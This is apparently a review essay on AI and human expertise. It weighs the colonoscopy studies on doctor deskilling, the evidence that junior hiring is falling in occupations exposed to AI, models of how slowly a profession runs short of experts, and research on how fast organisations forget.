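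On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This freed capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the second group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. But younger patients have fewer adenomas, and age was the study's best predictor of a finding. The statistical adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 and over, so it could miss age differences within each band. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination.

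Busy doctors may also have hurried. The time they spend inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the camera can strongly affect how much they find, but Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study has no data on it. Zhou also found it unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group.

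The results from days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the rate of 28.4% before it was introduced. The rate would fall both with and without AI if patients had fewer adenomas or doctors had less time to look for them. The figures also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that AI had lowered the doctors' own detection rate. They add that randomised trials may therefore overstate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it has made worse.

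In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) question whether there was a real loss of skill, because the study's other measures did not fall significantly. Those measures are weak evidence against a loss of skill. The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which almost exactly matches the proportional fall in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas found varies more from patient to patient than whether any are found at all. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, but doctors found only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to reveal a moderate change.

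The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. People who do unusually well for three months tend to do less well in the next three, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the two centres that started highest. It would not explain the average fall, though, because nobody had selected these doctors for doing well that autumn.

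Even if AI caused the whole fall, disuse is an unlikely reason. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, 82% as many as in the first, and that count excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Someone with decades of experience who does four-fifths of the usual number is hardly out of practice. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning would make it unlikely that their skills decayed much from disuse.

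Reduced attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. A habit of waiting for the marker could persist when the software is off. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention when a tool reliably handles part of a task, perhaps from scanning each frame to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed if the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice without it and separate audits of results with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

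#### What the Japanese and Norwegian results add

Japan is the closer check on Poland, because doctors in both countries were working with and without AI during the same period. At the Japanese centre, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived got better at finding them without it. Doctors who had started below 25% did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also notes that the research team included developers of the software. (The editorial is wrong to say that the Polish decline occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, since all 19 were experienced.)

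Doctors could improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. The patients in the rooms with and without AI may also have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between the patients. If so, patients in the rooms without AI may have had more to find, but this could hide a decline in skill only if the difference grew over the years.

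The Norwegian study tested whether any loss remains after AI is removed. For the six experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 would mean no change. The odds are the number of examinations with a finding divided by the number without. The starting rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.395, and multiplying those odds by the two ends of the interval gives rates of about 23% and 31%. The study is therefore compatible with a fall of 5 percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland, and with a gain of more than 2.

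The Polish and Norwegian studies do not clearly contradict each other. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89 that overlaps the Norwegian study's. If the true effects were identical, chance alone would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

The best single estimate of the effect in Norway is nevertheless close to zero. Its odds ratio of 0.93 is not adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the experienced doctors saw fewer patients returning for checks after earlier polyps, in whom they found new polyps about half the time. This change alone would lower the detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points, more than half of the observed fall of 1.1. Three of the six doctors had higher detection rates after AI than before it, and three had lower rates.

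The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but three of the seven did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the improvement almost disappears (odds ratio 1.03). Their examinations in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors early in their careers might have been expected to improve in that time. The lack of improvement could therefore be a sign of never-skilling, but it could equally mean that they had already reached a plateau, as trainees in another study did after about 300 colonoscopies. To tell which, Pedersen and colleagues would have needed a similar group who never had AI.

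Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear over time after AI is removed. Yuichi Mori co-authored both the Polish study and the paper offering this explanation, the most hopeful one. In the October review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes the Polish finding as an early signal that does not establish a lasting loss. Sánchez found no other direct study of the question, and so did not consider the Japanese and Norwegian results, which strengthen that conclusion. If AI caused any of the Polish fall, it probably did so by changing how carefully doctors looked. A lasting loss of a few percentage points remains possible.

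### Where skill lasts or grows

Using AI can make people better at working without it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-service agents who used software that suggested replies during live chats. Agents resolved about 15% more problems with the software. During outages, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. Outages are a good test because nobody chooses when they happen and agents cannot prepare for them. But they are short, so they don't show how agents would do if the software never came back.

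Trainee doctors may learn from AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies by each of six newly trained doctors in Poland. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look closely. With only three doctors in each group, one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference. The study's narrow confidence interval (2.9 to 7.6 points) doesn't account for this, because it was calculated as if each of the 6,000 patients had a different doctor.

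These trainees used the same brand of software as the 19 experienced Polish doctors whose detection rate fell. If both results are real, the software's effect may depend on how experienced doctors are when they start using it. A trainee learns to search with the alerts as feedback, while a doctor who already searches well may start to leave some of the searching to the software.

What people hand over also matters. A customer-service agent reads a suggested reply and decides whether to send it, and a trainee still has to steer the camera and judge what the software has marked. Both see many examples of good work while doing most of the task themselves, unlike the programmers who pasted in finished code. This may also explain why calculators have done little harm in schools. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved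 students' skills. A student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can make that decision too.

### How quickly each effect appears and passes

Reduced effort can show up after as little as ten or fifteen minutes of AI use. Never-skilling produces a measurable gap on a quiz after one session and in an exam after a series of lessons. In a profession, the gap appears only when the affected learners would have become competent, which may take years.

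No study of AI users has yet isolated the decay of an established skill, so any estimate of how long that decay takes to appear has to come from older research on disuse. Colonoscopy is poorly suited to studying this decay because the software never takes over the whole task. Doctors who use the software still examine the bowel several times a week, so even a firm finding of no loss would not apply to people who delegate a task completely.

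Radiotherapy planning comes closer to complete delegation. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes hospital staff who used an AI system to draw up treatment plans. Several said they had become slower at making plans without it, and the researchers asked a couple of them to make one from scratch during a workshop. One doctor already made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice. These personal accounts and the informal exercise suggest where skills may decay, but they can't show how fast because there are no measurements from before the AI arrived.

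Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the easiest learning harm to repair, at least in principle, because an employer can bring back the practice that AI displaced. Research on relearning supports this. They also consider it the most visible, because people start to do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only where someone still assesses people without AI, and most workplaces have nothing like the AI-free days at the Polish centres.

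It is still unknown how long recovery takes. None of the three colonoscopy studies reports repeated tests of the same doctors in the weeks after they stopped using AI. The Norwegian study comes closest, but it pools all the examinations in its last phase, and the experienced doctors did these on average about four months after their examinations with AI. If those doctors had been careless for the first two weeks without AI and then recovered, the pooled average would barely show it.

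Norway's national registry already holds the results, so researchers could compare the first few weeks without AI with the following months. Doctors who had only become less attentive should recover within days of noticing that the markers had gone. Doctors whose skills had become rusty should improve more gradually, as they did more examinations. Those who had never learned to search well would keep performing worse than colleagues trained without AI until someone taught them.

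## How long a profession takes to run short of experts

A profession can run short of experts even if none of them loses any skill, because experts retire and someone has to replace them. This kind of loss is slow, as with the debugging team, and the years of training in a profession delay it further.

### One hundred experts

If nobody loses a skill, the stock equation shortens to:

experts next year = experts who stay + juniors who qualify.

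Suppose a profession has 100 experts and training takes ten years. Each year 3% of the experts leave and three juniors qualify, so the number of experts stays the same. Employers then start taking on 20% fewer juniors and keep doing so. The number of experts stays at 100 for ten more years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. After that, only 2.4 juniors qualify each year. The number of experts falls to 99.4 in year 11 and to about 95 in year 20. It would eventually settle at 80, where the 3% who leave each year again equal the number who qualify.

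If employers notice the 5% shortfall in year 20 and restore entry at once, the stock of experts still falls for another decade, to about 91 in year 30, because the small intakes of the previous ten years are still in training. It then climbs slowly and returns to 95 in about year 50. The erosion lag in this example is 20 years, and it takes another 30 just to get back to a 5% shortfall.

How soon a shortfall appears depends heavily on the size of the cut.

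| Lasting cut in entry | Year in which the stock is 5% down | Stock in year 30 | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 95 | 90 |
| 20% | 20 | 91 | 80 |
| 50% | 14 | 77 | 50 |
| 100% | 12 | 54 | 0 |

These figures assume that experts of every age are equally likely to leave. If everyone instead works for 33 years after qualifying and then retires, a 20% cut in entry reduces the stock to 94 in year 20 and 88 in year 30. Restoring entry in year 20 would stop the fall in year 30. The stock would then stay at 88 until about year 43, when the first of the smaller intakes start to retire, and return to 100 in about year 63. A profession with many members close to retirement would run short sooner than in either case.

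Several people have suggested when such a shortage might appear. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, asked how firms would cope if "ten years in the future you have no one that has learned anything" (quoted in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a Brookings commentary by a university professor, warns that a firm that doesn't hire juniors today will be short of the experts they would have become in 15 years, and that senior experts in the 2040s will have weaker judgement than those working now. It adds that a slowdown in major discoveries might take another 30 years to notice.

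Nobody measured these dates. They are roughly the time a person needs to become senior. In the example, a cut in hiring cannot affect the number of experts before year 10, and only a near-total stop in hiring would produce a 5% shortfall soon afterwards. A 5% shortfall in year 15 requires a cut of about 35%, and one in year 30 requires a cut of about 11%. The range of 10 to 30 years is therefore reasonable for a profession that needs ten years to train people, but the shortfall from a small cut could take longer to appear.

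### When juniors learn less

Now suppose employers hire as before and three juniors a year still get the title, but AI does so much of their work that one in five never learns to do the hardest part unaided. The headcount stays at 100, but the number of experts falls as it did after the 20% cut, to 95 in year 20 and 91 in year 30. It could fall sooner, because AI also changes what people learn when they are already halfway through training.

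Payroll records show a cut in hiring within months, about ten years before the first missing junior would have qualified. No comparable record shows a fall in how much juniors learn. As the Brookings commentary points out, a junior analyst's memo looks the same whether or not AI did much of the work.

Some evidence suggests that the work of juniors is changing in this direction. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares US job advertisements from firms adopting generative AI with those from other firms. After 2023, tasks that AI can help with became less likely to appear in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, and tasks typical of senior jobs did not measurably replace them. Juniors at these firms may therefore be losing easy practice without getting harder practice in return, although advertisements are only a rough guide to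 the work people actually do.

The profession might recover faster in this case than after a hiring cut. The half-trained people are still in the profession and need only the training they missed, whereas new recruits have to start from the beginning.

### Why employers might train fewer people

Economists have modelled the supply of experts in at least three ways, with different assumptions about what AI changes. Friebel and colleagues study hiring inside firms. In their model a firm has a fixed amount of work to divide between seniors, who get more done, and juniors, who learn by doing some of it. Some of each group leave in every period. To keep its senior ranks full in the long run, the firm needs

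juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who learn the job × share of juniors who stay).

This ratio does not depend on productivity, so if AI makes people more productive, the firm ends up smaller but with the same balance of juniors and seniors. Staffing can swing sharply before it settles, though. With the numbers from one of the paper's simulations, a firm starts with about 41 seniors and 43 juniors. AI then raises a senior's output by 73% and a junior's by 2%. The seniors can now do nearly all the work, so the firm keeps only one junior. By the next period it has 24 seniors, fewer than the 29 it will need in the long run, and it takes on 40 juniors to fill the gap. Jobs are plentiful for juniors looking for work at that point, but those who looked a period earlier become a "lost cohort".

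In each period of this simulation, 41% of seniors leave, which would take about 17 years at 3% a year. With these illustrative numbers, the shortage of seniors arrives after about as long as in the simpler example. The swings also depend on how long training takes. If each period were one year, with 3% of seniors and 5% of juniors leaving and 10% of juniors becoming seniors, a senior would have to be about ten times as productive as a junior for hiring to overshoot. But in that version, some juniors become seniors after only a year. Employers are more likely to overshoot where training really takes ten years.

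In the basic model, firms can hire seniors on the open market, so none has a reason to train juniors for its own future. When seniors' knowledge is specific to the firm, the firm has to promote from within, and its value falls if it has no trained juniors to promote.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn unwritten know-how by working beside experts, and part of growth comes from the spread of the best methods. In the 2025 version, automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. The calculation assumes normal growth of 2% a year, about two-thirds of it from passing on know-how, and careers of 20 years as a novice and 20 as an expert.

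Ide calls these figures back-of-the-envelope, and they leave out new kinds of junior jobs and any help AI gives to innovation. In the 30% case, output is about 7% higher after ten years than it would have been without the automation, but almost 20% lower after a century. Growth that is slower by 0.35 percentage points a year takes about 20 years to cancel a 7% gain, so the economy can look better off for most of a generation.

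A revision in June 2026 reaches a similar result without any fall in entry-level jobs, so a count of those jobs would show no problem at any point. The best experts automate more and take on fewer novices. The remaining novices work under weaker mentors, learn less, and later have less to teach. In the paper's numerical example, automation raises output by about two-thirds at first, but after three periods, which seem to be ten years each, output drops below the path it was on before automation.

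The conclusion can reverse if automation lets the best experts run many more projects, because they may then teach more novices in total even though each project needs fewer. Ide acknowledges that there are no data yet on where displaced juniors end up, only press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller, less prestigious firms.

*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) uses the example of a law firm to explain Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's model of the bargain between apprentice and master. Junior lawyers cannot afford to buy their training, and a promise to pay for it later is hard to enforce, so they work for less than the value of what they produce. If AI does the routine work almost for free, Rayo says, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make a fully trained lawyer more productive, which gives juniors more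 to learn and makes them more valuable towards the end of their training.

In this model, training is certain to be worthwhile for the firm if a trained person with AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. Suppose a trained lawyer with AI brings in $400,000 a year and AI alone brings in $100,000. The ratio is 4, so the firm should train. If AI improves until it brings in $150,000 alone while the lawyer's figure stays the same, the ratio falls to 2.67 and training is no longer certain to be worthwhile, though it may still be. A firm could therefore go from training its usual number of juniors to training none after a modest improvement in AI. Firms would probably not all stop at once, because their ratios differ.

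### How far entry-level work has fallen

The relevant row of the table depends on how much entry has fallen. The best-known US estimate is from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. An occupation is exposed if language models could speed up many of its tasks, as in software development and customer service.

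In a revision with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19%, up from 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. The earlier figure of 16% is not comparable, because it was adjusted for firms and the new one is not. The change of method was sensible, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

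Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest, which accounts for the 19%. Almost everyone now in this age group was under 22 then, so the gap in employment is a fair guide to the gap in how many people are entering these two groups of occupations.

If the need for experts grows as fast as employment in the less exposed occupations, the relevant cut is 19%, and a 5% shortfall would arrive after about 20 years. If the need stays at its 2022 level, the relevant cut is 11%, and the same shortfall would take about 30 years. Both estimates assume that the cut lasts and that the missing young people do not enter the profession a few years late.

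So far, the experienced workforce matches the early years of the example. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths has grown by about 10%. Fewer young people have been leaving their jobs, so the shortfall among them comes mainly from reduced hiring. A US Census Bureau working paper from April 2026, reported by Silicon Canals, found much the same in government records. Ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds was 12% lower in the most exposed groups of industries and states, mostly because employers had hired fewer of them.

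#### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their figures do not establish what caused the pattern. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Education is the most serious complication. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the difference to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education might explain the difference instead of AI, or AI might have more effect on occupations with more graduates, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

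Hosseini and Lichtinger come closer to isolating AI's effect by looking at which firms adopted it. They used the online résumés of about 65 million workers and identified some 10,400 US firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, almost entirely because the firms hired fewer junior workers. Senior employment kept to its earlier trend. The fall began so soon after ChatGPT's release that AI can hardly have taken over the work already. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do, and note that the decline could prove temporary if those expectations were too high.

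In Denmark, adoption made no such difference. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined there too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career jobs more than others had. Chatbot users earned the same as comparable non-users, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 2% in earnings or hours.

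The two studies define adoption differently. The US study counts employers that advertise for an AI specialist, which is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, the Danish measure. In the Danish comparison group, about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even though their employers did nothing to promote them. And if employers throughout an occupation hire less because they expect AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters will not detect it. Still, the Danish result is good evidence that everyday chatbot use had not by itself reduced junior hiring by the end of 2024, when the data stop. The US gap has widened since then.

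Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for juniors' falling share of new hires. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home (a rank correlation of 0.77), and juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work remotely. AI exposure and remote work, tested separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between occupations with low and high exposure. When the two were tested together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level that chance could explain.

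Brynjolfsson and colleagues then adjusted their figures with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. One study covers juniors' share of new hires up to 2025 and the other covers the number of young people in work up to mid-2026, so AI may have become more important in the later period. Interest rates look like a weaker explanation. In a note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates poorly explain a fall that is so much larger at entry level. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

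Unemployment figures can miss a fall in the number of people entering a particular profession. A graduate who wanted to be a software developer but became a teacher counts as employed, even though software has one fewer future expert. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups of workers. This is reassuring about the graduates, but some professions could still be losing future experts.

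The fall in entry is therefore better established than AI's part in it. The cause makes no immediate difference to the stock equation, because a junior who was not hired in 2024 will not be an expert in 2034, but it does affect how long the cut will last. Lambert and Schindler consider their explanation the more hopeful one, because firms can learn to train people who work from home.

### Fewer students in computer science

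Students in the United States are turning away from computing as well. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges in the fall of 2026, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%. A year earlier, computer science enrolment at four-year colleges had dropped 8.1%, to about 606,000, according to the Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). If the two figures can be combined, four-year colleges have lost nearly a fifth of their computing students in two years.

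The number of new students may have fallen by more than that, because total enrolment includes people who chose the subject two or three years ago. Unless many of them have since switched, the drop must come from a much smaller first-year class. Someone who would have started in 2026 would have graduated in 2030 and, after ten years on the job, become an expert around 2040.

The number of experts could still fall less than the enrolment figures suggest. Many computing graduates never become experts, and the students who stay away may be those least interested in computing. Others may learn to program during a different degree. The 2026 figures are preliminary and do not show why students are choosing other subjects, such as health, where enrolment rose 6.2% at four-year colleges.

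### What could prevent a shortage

AI might help juniors learn faster. The experiments on learning with AI give some support for this when the system offers explanations and hints, but much less when it supplies answers. According to the Brookings commentary, AI could be an excellent tutor, but students mostly ask it for solutions, and a chatbot that refused would lose them to a competitor. This is one professor's impression, though it fits the behavior of many participants in the experiments.

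Even halving the training time from ten years to five would not fully make up for a 20% cut in entry. The same number of people would start, but each one who finished would have five more years as an expert. If everyone retires at a fixed age, this raises the long-run stock of experts from 80 to about 92. Closing the rest of the gap would require more of those who start to finish, which could happen because shorter training leaves less time to drop out. It would also halve the wait before a later rise in hiring took effect.

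In the model by Friebel and colleagues, faster learning leads to more seniors and permanently fewer juniors, so a fall in junior hiring could mean that juniors are becoming experts faster. The timing of the fall so far is evidence against this explanation. Faster learning should reduce junior numbers only after the first quick learners have qualified, whereas higher productivity reduces them immediately. At the firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, junior numbers fell immediately and promotion rates rose only slightly.

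Firms would probably start hiring again once seniors became scarce, and the model predicts a surge when they do, but scarcity is a late signal. If the employers in the example react as soon as the stock is down 1%, in year 12, the juniors they hire qualify in year 22, when the stock has fallen to 94. If they respond to the hiring figures instead and restore entry in year 3, the stock never falls below 98.

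Reacting early is hard for a single firm, because the people it trains can leave for a competitor that trained nobody. If every firm relies on hiring from the others, there will be nobody to hire. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes paid residencies in law, consulting and similar fields, where the main job would be to learn, as it is for newly qualified doctors. Firms that automate entry-level work would pay into a common fund to support them. Britain already has a similar scheme, the apprenticeship levy, which large employers can recover only by spending it on approved training. Such a scheme could begin before seniors were scarce, though it would not make training any quicker. It would also need applicants, and while Friebel and colleagues assume that there are always enough juniors to hire, this is less certain in a field that students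 are leaving.

Finally, the world may need fewer experts. If the need falls by 1% a year from the start, the profession with a 20% cut in entry never runs short. AI is improving quickly enough to make this a serious prospect in some fields. If it happens, training the usual number of juniors would leave some of them without the careers they had prepared for. Employers have to decide now how many to train, without knowing what AI will be able to do when today's recruits qualify in the mid-2030s. Training too many people wastes some of their effort, but a profession that trains too few may need decades to recover.

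The number of experts a profession needs also depends on whether they will ever have to work without AI. If one expert with AI can do the work of two, a profession that used to need 100 experts needs only 50 on an ordinary day. During a long AI outage, those 50 could do only half the work.

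## How fast organisations forget

An organisation can lose the ability to do a job even while everyone who used to do it still works there, because some of its knowledge is in the way people work together and in its files and tools. *Organisational forgetting* is the decline in what an organisation can do as people leave and routines fall out of use. Researchers have estimated how fast it happens in shipyards, an aircraft factory, pizza stores and ambulance companies. Their estimates range from losing a quarter of all experience every month to losing none.

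### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

Argote (2013) points out in *Organizational Forgetting* that people leave, records go missing, technologies stop working and social networks decay. All of this can happen to the debugging team once an agent does most of its work.

The team's members get rusty or leave, and their replacements learn less. The team also has routines, which are habits that involve several people. For example, one engineer reads the payment logs while another tries to reproduce the fault, and everyone knows whom to ask about the database, though nobody has written this down. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of aircraft production, cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who held that organisations "remember a routine largely by exercising it". If so, the team's routines will lapse when the AI agent handles the faults that called for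 them.

Documents last longer but go out of date. A guide to tracing faults describes the software as it was when the guide was written, and the agent may since have rewritten half the code. Diagnostic tools need maintenance, which is hard to justify when nobody uses them. For a while, one store of knowledge can make up for the loss of another. A veteran knows which page of the guide is wrong, and a good guide helps a newcomer whose teacher has left. The team may therefore notice nothing until a second store fails.

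### How researchers measure forgetting

Nobody can count what an organisation knows, so researchers infer it from costs. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect a fall of about 20% with every doubling of total output. This is a learning curve, and its usual form is

hours per unit = A × K^(−b),

where K is the organisation's experience, b is how strongly experience reduces the hours, and A is a constant. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a b of 0.32.

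In the original version, K is everything the organisation has ever made, so a plane from twenty years ago counts as much as last month's. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) allowed old experience to fade by adding a retention factor, λ:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t).

Here q(t) is the organisation's output in month t, and λ is the share of earlier experience it retains through the month. If λ is 1, no experience is lost.

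Suppose an organisation has 1,000 units of experience and keeps 96% of them each month (λ = 0.96). After a year without production, it would have 1,000 × 0.96^12 = 613 units, a loss of 39%. Half the experience would be gone after 17 months. The effect on labour hours depends on b. If b is 0.63, Benkard's estimate for aircraft, the next unit after the year's break would take 36% more hours than it would have taken before.

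Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best reproduces the hours an organisation actually needed. This works well only if output rises and falls. Benkard notes that when production is steady, the same figures could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Most studies measure only cost or speed, but *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analysed 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car maker and found that forgetting also affects gains in quality.

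### Two answers from the same shipyards

American shipyards built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience a month, according to a passage from César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025) reproduced in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

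Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to original records in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's rate at 3% to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct for a rate of 6%, but at 3% losing half would take nearly two years.

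The results probably differ partly because the ships varied more than earlier researchers had assumed. A yard that switches to a ship that is harder to build needs more hours. In a model that treats all ships as identical, those extra hours can look like forgetting and lower the estimate of λ. Thompson's records made it possible to allow for changes in what the yards were building.

The learning itself may also have been smaller than it looked. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), an earlier study of one of the largest yards, linked much of the rise in output per worker to more equipment per worker and lower ship quality, as measured by the chance of a ship developing fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Hours saved by building worse ships do not reflect much learning, and a later rise in hours might mean only that the yard had become more careful.

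### Lockheed's airliner

Lockheed built 250 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard had the labour hours for 238 of them. The 112th plane, built in the fifth year, took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Hours per plane then rose, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain.

Output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard argues that firms usually lay off workers when output falls and often cannot get them back when orders recover. Lockheed's union contract made this worse by letting senior workers move into vacant jobs and displace junior workers during layoffs, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Benkard's best estimate of λ is 0.96 a month, the value used in the example above.

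Lockheed also introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in the late 1970s. Building one version added only about 70% as much experience for the other, and the first of the new planes took roughly 25% more labour than one of the old type would have. When Benkard ignored this difference, his estimate of λ was 0.952, which would leave 55% of experience after a year instead of 61%. That error is much smaller than the gap between the two shipyard estimates. Either changes of ship mattered far more in the yards than the new version did at Lockheed, or Thompson's better records also changed the estimate in other ways.

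Some economists doubt that Lockheed forgot much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at a rival manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Once the model included parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes, forgetting played a much smaller role. The Lockheed half of their case is weaker because they had no data on parts shortages there and used a substitute measure.

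They also looked at costs around strikes, when supervisors kept working on the line. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. The small rise is consistent with Benkard's estimates, which imply that three months without any production would add only about 8% to the hours per plane. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with those estimates, because they imply that regaining half the lost experience would take about 17 months if production resumed at its old rate.

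### How much of the loss comes from people leaving

Researchers cannot tell from a firm's total output whether its workers forgot things or left. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates the two using records of individual paramedics in Mississippi, going back to 1991. It measures performance by the time a crew took to get an injured patient to hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

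The ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25% after a year. Paramedics who stayed kept 77% of their experience each quarter, while a company kept only 37% of the experience of those who had left. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting, but even if nobody had left, the companies would have kept only about 35% of their experience after a year.

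Earlier researchers tried to allow for turnover by adding hiring and departure rates to their models. When David and Brachet compared each area with itself over time, they found that these rates revealed little. A company that loses its best paramedic and one that loses a beginner record the same turnover. This may be why Argote, Beckman and Epple found no significant effect of hiring and firing on productivity in the shipyards.

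Knowledge can also come back from elsewhere in an organisation. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores with ten owners for a year and a half. The stores quickly lost what they had learned from experience, faster than Lockheed did, according to Benkard. Knowledge spread only between stores with the same owner. A store that had forgotten something could presumably relearn it from another of its owner's stores, but a company that introduces the same AI system in every branch at once removes that possibility.

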